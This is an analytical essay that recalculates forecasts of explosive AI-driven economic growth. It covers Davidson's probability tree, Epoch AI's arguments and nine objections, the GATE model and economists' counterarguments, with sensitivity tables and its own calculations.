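In the reconstruction, the probability of explosive growth stays above 10% under most changes to a single input. It drops below 10% only if the arrival probability falls below 14%, the tendency falls below 26%, or the chance of a bottleneck rises above 75%. Setting the weight on idea-based models to zero still leaves it at 16%.

It also holds for combinations of Davidson's more cautious judgements. The two lower bounds in his blog post, 30% and one third, give 11% in the formula, which includes the small chance of explosive growth without AI. Low readings of all three arrival sources, combined with a 50% chance of a bottleneck, give 15%.

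But a reader who doubts several of his judgements can get below 10% without choosing an extreme value for all of them:

- With arrival at 15% and w at 0.5, the headline is 9%.
- With arrival at 15% and the bottleneck at 40%, it is also 9%.
- With arrival at 30%, w at 0.5 and the bottleneck at 60%, it is again 9%.

The 15% for arrival was the best estimate in Davidson's own prior-based report, so it was not an eccentric choice in 2021. The floor held under the changes of mind that he thought he was likely to have, but it may not hold under every reasonable set of inputs.

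The floor is easier to check if t and b are combined into a single conditional probability, the chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives. With Davidson's 45% for arrival, this chance has to be about 20% or more for the headline figure to reach the floor. Clancy's range of 10% to 20% would give a headline figure between 6% and 10%, and adjusting for his lower growth threshold would reduce it further.

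### The same tree with AI likely to arrive

A reasonable probability of a virtual worker by 2080 is now about 60% to 90%, with 80% near the middle. Survey results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) fall in the lower part of this range. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

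Multiplying the 80% by the 75% gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, so the chance by 2080 should be between 60% and 80%. Linear interpolation between 2065 and 2100 gives 69%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. With Davidson's other inputs, 69% gives a headline figure of 42%.

The panel's AGI is close to a virtual worker but a little easier to achieve. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only on 90% of the tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. On the other hand, the panel may be too cautious about the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

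An arrival probability of 95% is a high case that suits someone who thinks current methods are almost sure to lead to a virtual worker. Some forecasts of narrower milestones support that view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster gives fully automated coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. AI that can replace programmers might also struggle with other jobs, though 45 more years is a long time to overcome that.

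In the same update, forecasters predict the date of automated coding by combining three methods, using their own weights. The methods are based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. But Daniel Kokotajlo observes that with his estimates all three give basically the same answer, so his choice of weights hardly affects his prediction.

The table shows the headline probability for different arrival probabilities (own calculations). Each row changes only what its label describes, and the values in a range are listed in the same order as the change.

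| Change to Davidson's other inputs | Arrival 15% | Arrival 45% | Arrival 80% | Arrival 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 28% | 48% | 57% |
| Weight on idea-based models, 0 to 1 | 7% to 12% | 16% to 31% | 27% to 54% | 32% to 63% |
| Weight on semi-endogenous models, 75% to 50% | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Chance of a bottleneck, 10% to 60% | 13% to 7% | 34% to 16% | 58% to 26% | 69% to 31% |
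| Explosive growth without AI, 2% to 10% | 11% to 18% | 28% to 33% | 48% to 50% | 57% to 58% |
| Idea-based weight of 0.5 and a 60% chance of a bottleneck | 6% | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| Direct estimate of 75% for explosive growth given AI | 13% | 35% | 60% | 71% |

If the probability that AI arrives is 95%, raising w from 0 to 1 changes the headline probability of explosive growth by 32 percentage points, about twice as much as at 45%. The effect of the bottleneck also doubles. Both effects depend on AI arriving, which is about twice as likely at 95%. The chance of explosive growth without AI then hardly affects the headline probability.

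The derivatives show the same change. The derivative for arrival is still 0.58, but the derivative for the tendency rises from 0.34 to 0.71, and that for the bottleneck goes from −0.36 to −0.76. Once arrival is more than about 73% likely, a one-percentage-point change in the bottleneck probability moves the headline figure more than the same change in the arrival probability.

The range of arrival probabilities has also narrowed. The lowest and highest figures available to Davidson in 2021 put the headline probability anywhere from 4% to 54%, while the present range of 60% to 90% puts it between 37% and 54%, a difference of 17 points. With arrival at 80%, varying the bottleneck probability from 10% to 60% changes the headline probability by 32 points. Varying the weight on idea-based models changes it by 27 points if the range includes rejecting those models altogether, but by 13 points if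 the range runs from equal weighting to full confidence. Bottlenecks therefore now matter most, and whether growth theory or arrival comes second depends on how much doubt about growth theory one considers reasonable.

The weights on the arrival forecasts still matter. With Davidson's weights, the updated readings give a 75% chance of arrival and a headline figure of 46%. Leaving out the prior-based report raises these to 85% and 51%. The five-point rise in the headline figure is modest for dropping a whole source, but it is larger than the change from consistently adjusting the semi-endogenous weight in the original tree.

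The higher arrival forecasts also leave out the doubt about robotics that Davidson included in his reading of Cotra. If there is a 20% chance that suitable robots do not follow in time, the headline probability with arrival at 80% falls from 48% to 39%.

The 10% floor is harder to break when AI is likely to arrive. With arrival at 80%, the conditional probability of explosive growth would have to be below 12% to break it, and with arrival at 95%, about 10% or lower. Davidson's other robust claim, that a slowdown also has a probability above 10%, becomes harder to sustain. With arrival at 95%, the probability of slower growth falls from 40% to 13%, or to 8% if the idea-based models also get all the weight. The probability of steady growth remains at 15% with his original view of growth theory.

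A survey of economists and other specialists suggests that actual disagreements have shifted in the same direction. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked participants to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to give each scenario a probability. This separated disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI ability. They found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about the economic effects.

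In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Yet the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5% in 2050, and the economists' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. No group expected growth close to 30%. These forecasts cover only the US in 2050, and world growth could still accelerate in the decades before 2100. But a forecaster who used them as a guide, and gave explosive growth a 5% chance if such AI arrives, would get an overall probability of about 5% even if the AI were 95% likely to arrive.

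## How did Epoch AI reach "about even", and what would change it?

Davidson covers all unforeseen bottlenecks with a single 25% probability. In their 2023 Epoch AI paper, revised in July 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu present three arguments for explosive growth and separately rate how likely each of nine objections is to block it. They conclude that the odds are about even, without putting numerical weights on growth models.

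Epoch AI gives no formula for getting from the nine ratings to the final odds. The ratings are compatible with any probability from 9% to 90%, depending on how one reads the labels and how much the objections overlap (own calculation).

### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu rely most on the feedback between output and research. This feedback makes growth accelerate if the inputs that investment can increase have a combined exponent above 0.68. They call the evidence for this argument moderately strong.

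Semi-endogenous models fit the long acceleration in growth and its end. They also imply that economic growth should not greatly exceed the fastest possible population growth, and it hasn't. An appendix gives the ratio of output growth to population growth as about 1.5, which seems to be a mistake. With the same parameters, output should grow about 2.4 times as fast as population, because capital has to keep pace with output (own calculation). This slightly weakens the claim about population growth but doesn't affect the case for acceleration. Epoch AI would still put some weight on other explanations of growth, such as the quality of institutions, but doesn't say how much.

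Another argument relies only on the size of the AI workforce and assumes that technology stands still. Output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L counts human and AI workers together, K is other capital and A is constant. Doubling L and K doubles output, so growth does not accelerate. But it can settle at a high rate if AI workers are cheap enough to buy in large numbers. When the economy invests a share s of its output and each AI worker costs c dollars, growth settles at about

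growth rate = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

before depreciation. To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At the prices they used, that costs about $15,000 per worker. Growth then reaches 30% if the economy saves and invests about 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries and low for East Asian ones.

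The necessary savings rate is probably higher than 20%. The cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, but the growth calculation treats depreciation as negligible. Epoch AI notes that the necessary rate would double to 40% if all capital lost 30% of its value each year. Its later growth model uses annual depreciation rates of 30% for chips and 6.5% for other capital. With those rates, the economy would have to save about 35%. At the world's actual savings rate of about 27%, growth would be 18% a year (own calculations).

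The result also depends on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, as higher estimates suggest, that cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6% at the same 20% savings rate. Hardware prices were halving every 2.5 years when the authors wrote, so a tenfold fall would take about eight years at that rate. Robots would add to the cost. An industrial robot for spot welding costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7% (own calculations). The authors expect robots to become much cheaper as production expands.

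Another objection is that more workers might only produce more of the same things. Doubling the population would double output without making anyone richer, whereas AI workers would have to raise consumption per person. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI could not speed up research.

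### A surge from automation alone

Automation could also raise output so much, so quickly, that growth is explosive for a while even if it later returns to normal. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the economy into many tasks and let f be the share that AI cannot do cheaply. The parameter ρ measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is negative when tasks depend on one another, and a more negative value means worse bottlenecks. If AI supplies practically unlimited work on its tasks, and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

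f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If AI leaves people a tenth of the tasks (f = 0.1), each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. With ρ at −1, unlimited AI work on the other nine tenths raises output another tenfold, so the total gain is 100-fold.

The table applies the formula to other values (own calculations). In Epoch AI's later model, −0.65 is the default and −5 is the lowest value.

| Share of tasks left to people | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
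|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 25% | 34-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 10% | 345-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold | 16-fold |

Whether such a gain counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. At 30% a year, output grows 100-fold in 17.6 years and 8-fold in 7.9 years. An 8-fold gain spread evenly over 20 years would be only 11% a year (own calculations).

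Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of their arguments. Nobody knows what f will be. They take plausible values of ρ, about −1.2 to −0.14, from research on how easily capital can replace labour in the US economy, not on how easily one task can replace another. AI labour would also be limited. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

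### Nine objections

An appendix to the paper defines the table's labels numerically. "Unlikely" means a 10–33% chance that the objection blocks explosive growth, and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Rating | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The gains are huge, and cheaper training makes rules harder to enforce |
| Land, energy or another input stays scarce | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, and built-up land nearly 70-fold |
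| Automation takes too long | Unlikely | Full automation should follow the first large effects within 30–40 years |
| AI is hard to align with its users' aims | Unlikely | The problem would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Official estimates of output have not usually been biased |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | A larger AI workforce could raise output anyway |
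| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | Even a preference covering 25% of tasks would allow an 8-fold gain |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The Earth could support computation for about 10^17 AI workers |

The case for a scarce input begins with a base rate. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or thirtyfold, since the beginning of farming, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing along with output. Explosive growth needs one more order of magnitude. A version of Laplace's rule turns this record into

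1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

as the chance that another bottleneck appears first. Erdil and Besiroglu go lower for several reasons. They find plenty of room for more energy use and building. Existing estimates put the combined exponent on labour and capital well above 0.68. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, and reached 15% at its fastest, so 30% would be only double what a large country has already done. And a larger AI workforce could still produce explosive growth for a time before a bottleneck took hold.

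These adjustments are reasonable, but they cover only the bottlenecks the authors could think of. The base rate was useful because it also covered bottlenecks they missed. But that rate comes from a single event, so 40% is a weak starting point, and "unlikely" can still mean a probability as high as 33%.

On regulation, they expect something closer to nuclear arms control than to the regulation of nuclear power, because AI would bring military as well as economic advantages. They also cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s and failed to stop either. But Britain was trying to keep the machines from other countries, whereas a government worried about AI might limit its own country's use of the technology. The example is therefore weak evidence about domestic rules on AI.

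The objection that automation takes too long depends on how growth is spread over the transition. Suppose ρ is −1 and the share of tasks left to people falls steadily from 100% to 10% over 40 years. Output rises 100-fold, an average of 12% a year. But growth is only 5% in the first year and reaches 33%, 40% and 50% in the last three, because each task automated late removes a larger part of the remaining bottleneck. If the same transition takes 80 years, growth peaks at 24% (own calculations). Epoch AI's argument therefore requires automation to take no more than several decades, and its researchers think even 30 to 40 years would be slow.

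A 40-year transition of this kind would meet Epoch AI's one-year definition of explosive growth but fail Davidson's ten-year test. The low rating for slow automation is therefore more justified under Epoch AI's definition than under Davidson's.

Alignment matters here because it may leave some decisions and checks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu say that alignment problems could quite plausibly block explosive growth if 25% of tasks remain unautomated and ρ is −2. But they use the same two numbers to argue that a preference for human work probably would not block it, since output would still rise 8-fold. If the same share of tasks remains, the formula gives the same gain for both objections, so they can differ only in how long the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu do suggest that alignment problems could cause long delays.

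Their ratings also depend on what they want to measure. They rate it unlikely that official statistics would miss explosive growth, but exceptionally unlikely (below 1%) that measurement would block it "in a sense that we would care about". The objection therefore hardly matters to readers interested in the physical economy, but it still applies to forecasts of official GWP.

### The hidden weight on overlap

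Explosive growth, once AI can do the work, requires that none of the nine objections blocks it. If the objections were independent, the chance would be

P = (1 − u)^5 × (1 − v)^4

where u is the probability for each "unlikely" objection and v the probability for each "very unlikely" one. If they overlapped completely, so that the less likely ones blocked growth only in cases where the more likely ones did too, the chance would be 1 − u. The table gives both for three readings of the labels (own calculations).

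| Reading of the labels | Independent | Fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest: 10% and 1% | 57% | 90% |
| Illustrative: 20% and 5% | 27% | 80% |
| Highest: 33% and 10% | 9% | 67% |

With the middle reading, someone who accepts every rating could publish 27% or 80%. No disagreement about regulation, land or research would be involved.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives too low a result. They think the most plausible common cause is how well large numbers of advanced AIs can solve problems. If the AIs do this very well, they will help people get around most bottlenecks. If not, automation will bring smaller gains, investment will be slower, and governments will give up less by regulating. The parameter ρ is another common cause, because several objections work only if tasks depend heavily on one another.

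The authors give no number for the correlation, but their conclusion implies one. Suppose a forecaster puts a weight h on full overlap and the rest on independence. With the middle reading,

P = 0.27 + 0.53h

and an even chance requires h to be about 0.44. This works like a model weight, except that it never appears in the paper. Moving it by 0.10 changes the result by about 5 percentage points. The label for the authors' final judgement, "about as likely as not", covers 33% to 66%, which corresponds to values of h from 0.12 to 0.74 (own calculations).

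The objections would overlap this much only if they had a strong common cause. Suppose advanced AIs are very good at solving problems in half of all cases. In this good half, each "unlikely" objection has a 5% chance of blocking growth and each "very unlikely" one has a 1% chance. In the bad half, the chances are 35% and 9%, so the averages are still 20% and 5%. The chance that nothing blocks growth is then 74% in the good half and 8% in the bad half, or 41% overall. To get slightly above 50%, no objection could ever succeed in the good half, and the chance that at least one succeeds in the bad half would have to be 95% (own calculations).

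Epoch AI may have had lower probabilities in mind. With 12% for "unlikely" and 3% for "very unlikely", both within the ranges of those labels, treating the objections as independent gives 47% (own calculation). The ratings are too broad to show whether Epoch AI reached "about even" through low probabilities or through a strong correlation between the objections. If one objection fails, a forecaster who relies on correlation should take this as a sign that others will fail too, while a forecaster who treats the objections as independent should remove only that one.

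Correlation between the objections also matters for Epoch AI's lower limit. Epoch AI calls a probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. But the highest reading of its own labels for the objections gives 9% if the objections are independent. With that reading, reaching 20% requires a weight of about 0.19 on overlap (own calculation).

Changing a single rating affects the result more for some ratings than for others. The last column of the next table uses a weight of 0.44, which makes the starting point even (own calculations).

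| Change to the middle reading | Independent | Fully overlapping | Weight of 0.44 on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 80% | 50% |
| One "unlikely" objection ruled out | 33% | 80% | 54% |
| All four "very unlikely" objections ruled out | 33% | 80% | 54% |
| Scarce input at its 40% base rate | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| Regulation at 50% | 17% | 50% | 31% |

Ruling out one objection raises the probability of explosive growth only slightly because the others remain, but making one much more likely has a larger effect because a single serious obstacle is enough to prevent it. A reader can therefore doubt the paper's conclusion while accepting most of the paper. For example, giving regulation an even chance of blocking explosive growth is enough alone to lower the result to about 31%.

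All these calculations assume that explosive growth is certain if nothing on the list blocks it. The authors don't claim that, and they warn that their models have not been tested under conditions like these. A 10% chance of some other failure would reduce the 50% to 45%.

### What the even odds refer to

Erdil and Besiroglu give joint odds for automation and explosive growth in their introduction, but conditional odds in their discussion. Epoch AI's accompanying blog post, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also starts with joint odds of about even, but ends by putting them at "perhaps slightly better than even".

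If both statements in the paper mean exactly 50%, advanced AI has to be certain. They are easier to reconcile if "about as likely as not" covers its full range of 33–66%. With a conditional probability of 66%, a joint probability of 50% requires at least a 76% chance of advanced AI this century. If "slightly better than even" means 55%, that chance must be at least 83% (own calculations).

The table shows how much the choice matters (own calculations). Besiroglu has put the chance of such AI at about 80%. The 54% and 88% figures are the combined model-based and judgement-based forecasts from Epoch AI's 2023 review.

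| Chance of advanced AI by 2100 | Joint probability if the conditional is 50% | Conditional probability if the joint is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 27% | 93% |
| 80% | 40% | 63% |
| 88% | 44% | 57% |

The two readings differ by at most about 13 percentage points at 80% or above, which is tolerable for a forecast this rough. They differ much more at 54%, where the paper's introduction implies near-certainty about the economics but its discussion implies that explosive growth is fairly unlikely.

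The conditional reading is better supported. The nine ratings concern what happens after AI can replace workers, and the paper states in a footnote that it does not argue for the unconditional view. It cites other work for evidence that such AI is plausible this century. The joint odds in the introduction therefore include an AI forecast that the paper does not derive.

The same distinction affects the comparison with Open Philanthropy. Davidson's conditional estimate is 60%, against Epoch AI's 50%, even though his definition of explosive growth is stricter. The paper incorrectly describes his 30% as conditional, which would lead readers to conclude that Epoch AI is more confident than Davidson about what AI would do to growth.

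The nine ratings would give Davidson's 60% if the weight on overlap were raised from 0.44 to 0.62. Putting Epoch AI's 50% into his tree, with an 80% chance that the AI arrives, gives an overall probability of 40%, compared with 48% on his own assumptions (own calculations). This gap is small next to the differences due to the definition of explosive growth and to unstated views about correlation.

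### A model that simulates the transition

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a more detailed growth model, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It simulates a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips and in research on better chips and algorithms.
2. More computation allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, and to run more AI workers on each.
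3. The extra labour raises output, as in the argument from a larger AI workforce.
4. Part of the new output pays for more chips and research.

A planner with perfect foresight chooses investments to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. *GATE* assumes that technology outside AI never improves, partly because letting AI speed up research in general would often produce hyperbolic growth, and the method cannot easily handle consumption that rises without limit. The model therefore leaves out the research feedback that Erdil and Besiroglu consider their strongest argument. Any explosive growth in its results comes from AI workers and automation alone.

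Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings growth passes 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%. They had expected the tasks left to people to slow growth much more.

They then switched on three optional settings that slow growth. One reduces the return on research, to represent companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate. The last keeps workers from moving out of automated jobs, which worsens the bottleneck in the remaining ones. By the earlier formula, automating 40% of tasks could raise the effective amount of labour at most 3.7-fold if workers can move and 2.2-fold if they cannot (own calculation). With all three settings on, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and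 explosive growth appears only around full automation.

In these results, growth could be explosive under the default settings even if people still did a third or more of the work, but in the more cautious version of the model AI has to do nearly all of it. Someone who expects alignment problems or the law to reserve a quarter of all tasks for people could therefore accept the cautious version and still doubt that growth would reach 30%.

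The launch post, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), describes growth during automation as 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that four settings matter most: how much computation full automation requires, how early AI starts automating tasks, how quickly research improves chips, and how quickly it improves algorithms. The default for full automation is 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. It comes from Cotra's 2020 report, so the model's dates are only partly independent of her forecasts.

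The permitted values of ρ run from −5 to −0.2. If half of all tasks are automated and workers can move freely between tasks, AI could eventually multiply the effective amount of labour by at most 2.3 at ρ = −5 and at most 64 at ρ = −0.2 (own calculation). Potlogea and Ho say that growth usually still accelerates greatly even when bottlenecks are much stricter than the default. This is useful evidence that a few slow tasks would not be enough to keep growth normal. It is weaker evidence about whether growth would reach the 30% threshold, because 12% growth would also be a large acceleration.

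There are good reasons not to take the model's numbers literally. With the default settings, it gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also calls for $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that the Stargate project planned. They think the world may be investing too little, but also that the model may leave out something investors know about. For example, it assumes that AI workers can do physical jobs without robots. It also leaves out regulation, although users can add limits of their own.

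Epoch AI does not turn these results into a probability, and says the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts. Potlogea and Ho recommend optimism with moderate confidence, and think that people who are nearly certain either way are probably wrong. The only percentages they give for explosive growth, below 1% and above 99%, illustrate the extreme positions they reject.

To produce a probability, someone would have to decide how likely each combination of settings is, and how likely it is that the model leaves out something decisive. Epoch AI later said the model has more than forty parameters, with optional parts that can make it especially unstable. The range in the launch post therefore can't be used as a probability distribution, and the share of simulations that pass 30% would only reflect how someone chose the settings.

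The model is mainly evidence about one of the nine objections, slow automation. Even with cautious assumptions about research, Epoch AI finds that the world could assemble enough computation to automate most tasks within two decades. If a reader therefore halved the probability for slow automation from 20% to 10%, the combined result would rise only from 27% to 30% if the objections are independent, and would not change if they fully overlap (own calculation). The objections about regulation, alignment and unknown bottlenecks would remain.

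### New evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 work concerns several of the individual objections. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives a new reason to think that research may be harder to speed up than growth models assume. A second factory can double output by copying the first, but a second research team that copies the first only produces the same idea again, which is almost worthless. Progress may therefore depend on how well people or AIs can divide research, coordinate it and combine the results.

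In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, a given percentage increase in research investment speeds up progress by the same proportion at any level of investment. If research can only be divided among so many researchers, adding millions of AI researchers could speed up progress less than the equations imply. That would weaken their best-supported argument, but the argument based on the AI workforce would still hold because it doesn't require new ideas. Raising this objection's probability from 5% to 20% lowers the combined result from 27% to 22% if the objections are independent (own calculation).

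Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects its research, includes a newer estimate, from August 2026, that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 points because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. A 2-point error would be serious when growth is 2% or 3%, but it could hide explosive growth only if the true rate were barely above 30%.

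The cost of AI is falling much faster than the hardware prices that Erdil and Besiroglu used. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. By the growth formula for an expanding AI workforce, a tenfold fall in the cost of a worker raises the growth rate fivefold (own calculation). The tests do not measure the cost of replacing a whole worker, and they leave out robots, so the price of performance cannot simply replace the $15,000. But its fall makes the high estimates of computing cost a weaker reason for doubt than they were in 2023.

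The number of AI workers may be a tighter limit. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on more efficient open models. Even if 171 million agents worked around the clock and each did as much per hour as a person, they would match only about a fifth of the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers (own calculation). A sudden 100-fold rise in output would need far more chips or much more efficient agents.

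## Why do other economists and forecasters reach lower or higher figures?

Davidson and Epoch AI differ by only about ten percentage points on the chance of explosive growth given advanced AI. Other economists think it much less likely. Clancy gives 10% to 20%, one reviewer of Davidson's report gave about zero, and economists in a 2026 survey thought even 10% growth unlikely after rapid progress in AI. These lower figures come from doubts about how much work AI would take over and whether any growth model would still apply afterwards. No choice of weights on rival growth theories in Davidson's tree produces figures that low.

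### Clancy and Besiroglu on the last few tasks

Clancy and Besiroglu agree on several points despite their different estimates. Clancy accepts Besiroglu's account of what the growth models imply, and he expects AI to raise growth. Both think explosive growth probably requires automation that is either complete or much faster than in the past.

Clancy doubts that this will happen, and explains why with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In his version, inventing enough technology for 2% growth takes a huge number of tasks, all of them necessary. Research also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining ones, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Under these conditions, a century of automation without faster growth is to be expected.

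The same model shows how far automation would have to go. If machines do their tasks almost instantly, then

growth = 2% × 1/(f × D)

where f is the share of research tasks left to people and D is how much harder research has become, starting from 1. Growth reaches 20% when machines do 90% of the tasks. But faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. If difficulty rises with the level of technology, ten years of 20% growth would raise D to about 2.5, and machines would have to do 96% of the tasks by the end. For ten years at 30%, the share would have to rise from 93% to 98%. With a quarter of the tasks left to people, growth would reach only 8% and then decline (own calculations).

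Besiroglu thinks Clancy's argument holds only if AI cannot do about a quarter or more of all tasks, which he finds implausible. Even if AI could not do those tasks, he expects automation to raise output 10- to 100-fold. They disagree partly because Besiroglu counts the extra goods and services that AI workers would produce, while the model Clancy describes covers only research.

His example assumes a fairly strict bottleneck. With 75% of tasks automated, it would take ten times as many digital workers to match a doubling of all human inputs. In the earlier notation, this means a ρ of about −2 if people stay in their old tasks. But his conclusion also depends on speed. A 16-fold gain over 30 years is growth of 9.7% a year, and a 100-fold gain over 25 years is only 20% a year (own calculations). His conclusion therefore requires a gain near the top of his range, or a transition in which most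 of the growth comes in a short burst. He expects full automation in any case, and thinks the computing power needed for 90% of tasks will become available at most a few decades after the power needed for the first 20%.

Past automation supports Clancy's view. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did sums by hand, rising wages increased the incentive to automate, and research spending grew, yet US economic growth per person stayed near 2% a year. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes everywhere else. A general AI could take over many tasks at once, and investment can increase computing power much faster than the number of engineers. He says the computation used to train AI grew 100-million-fold in a decade, though the six-month doubling time he gives would make it about a million-fold. Clancy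 points out that this growth had not shown up in the economy either.

The historical record is good evidence about partial automation, but it isn't enough to determine what happens when people are no longer needed at all, because that has never happened.

Clancy's main reason for a low figure is what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". AI might lack robots, raw materials or training data, or have to learn a job as slowly as an apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Audiences want human performers, many professions require a licence, and some intelligence goes into contests that produce nothing, such as rival advertising campaigns. He thinks no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but together they would, because the output of the sectors that AI transforms would become cheap and those sectors would shrink as a share of the economy.

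Besiroglu answers several of these points individually. A company could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at about the same time instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. A scarce material would matter only if it were vital, hard to replace and impossible to produce in much larger amounts. These are reasonable answers to single obstacles, but Clancy's argument is about how many obstacles there are, and he calls many of the replies speculative. Epoch AI's nine objections had the same problem of overlap.

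They also differ on how far to trust theory. Clancy thinks the models point to faster growth but cannot support strong numerical forecasts so far outside experience. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) similarly describes Davidson's and Epoch AI's reports as useful thought experiments but limited in method. Besiroglu thinks historical accelerations and double-digit growth in East Asia are reason enough to judge the arguments on their merits. By the end of the debate he recommends a probability between 25% and 75%, a range that still excludes Clancy's estimate.

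Some of the disagreement may come from the condition in their question. AI that automates "the vast majority" of tasks could do 90% of them or all of them, and the difference has an enormous effect on growth in the model above. Besiroglu and Clancy could therefore have the same confidence in the same growth theory and still publish different probabilities. Suppose both men gave explosive growth an 80% chance if automation became complete and 5% if it did not. Besiroglu's 65% would then imply an 80% chance of complete automation, and a figure of 15% for Clancy would imply 13% (own calculation).

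Newer work on automated research supports Clancy's doubts. Trammell argued in 2026 that research may be hard to divide among many researchers. If doubling the people on a task speeds it up by only 41%, speeding it up tenfold takes a hundred times as many people, so machines would have to do 99% of research tasks instead of 90% to free enough people (own calculation). With cautious settings, Epoch AI's *GATE* model also produces explosive growth only when automation is nearly complete. The conditional probability therefore depends heavily on whether the condition is automating most tasks or all of them.

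### What the reviewers of Davidson's report would change

Davidson notes in his summary that Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the draft report. Most of the reviewers' objections concern the probability of a bottleneck or his trust in growth models in general, and few concern his choice between theories.

One economist thought 30% growth very unlikely, without giving a number, and objected to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold and might do so again. The ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. Growth has clearly risen by about 3 percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less, but replied that an economist in 1600 who reasoned in percentage points would have wrongly dismissed 3% growth. His reply is a good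 reason not to rule out 30% growth, but only weak evidence that it is likely. In the tree, the tenfold argument directly supports only the 2% chance of an explosion without AI, so dropping it would lower the headline probability by about one percentage point.

The same reviewer's argument about bottlenecks matters far more. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but corn is now so cheap that such harvests hardly affect total output. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up economic growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would take a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one requires experiments as well as ideas.

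The reviewer calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise, using a ρ of −0.5. His figure is correct if workers stay in their current tasks, and it becomes eightfold if they move to the tasks that AI has not taken over. A rise of only 50% would require a ρ of about −1.7 and workers who cannot move. If they can move, output at least doubles, however strict the bottleneck (own calculations). Davidson's arithmetic is therefore stronger. But even an eightfold gain falls short of the 13.8-fold increase that ten years of 30% growth would bring, so automating half the tasks would not meet his own test.

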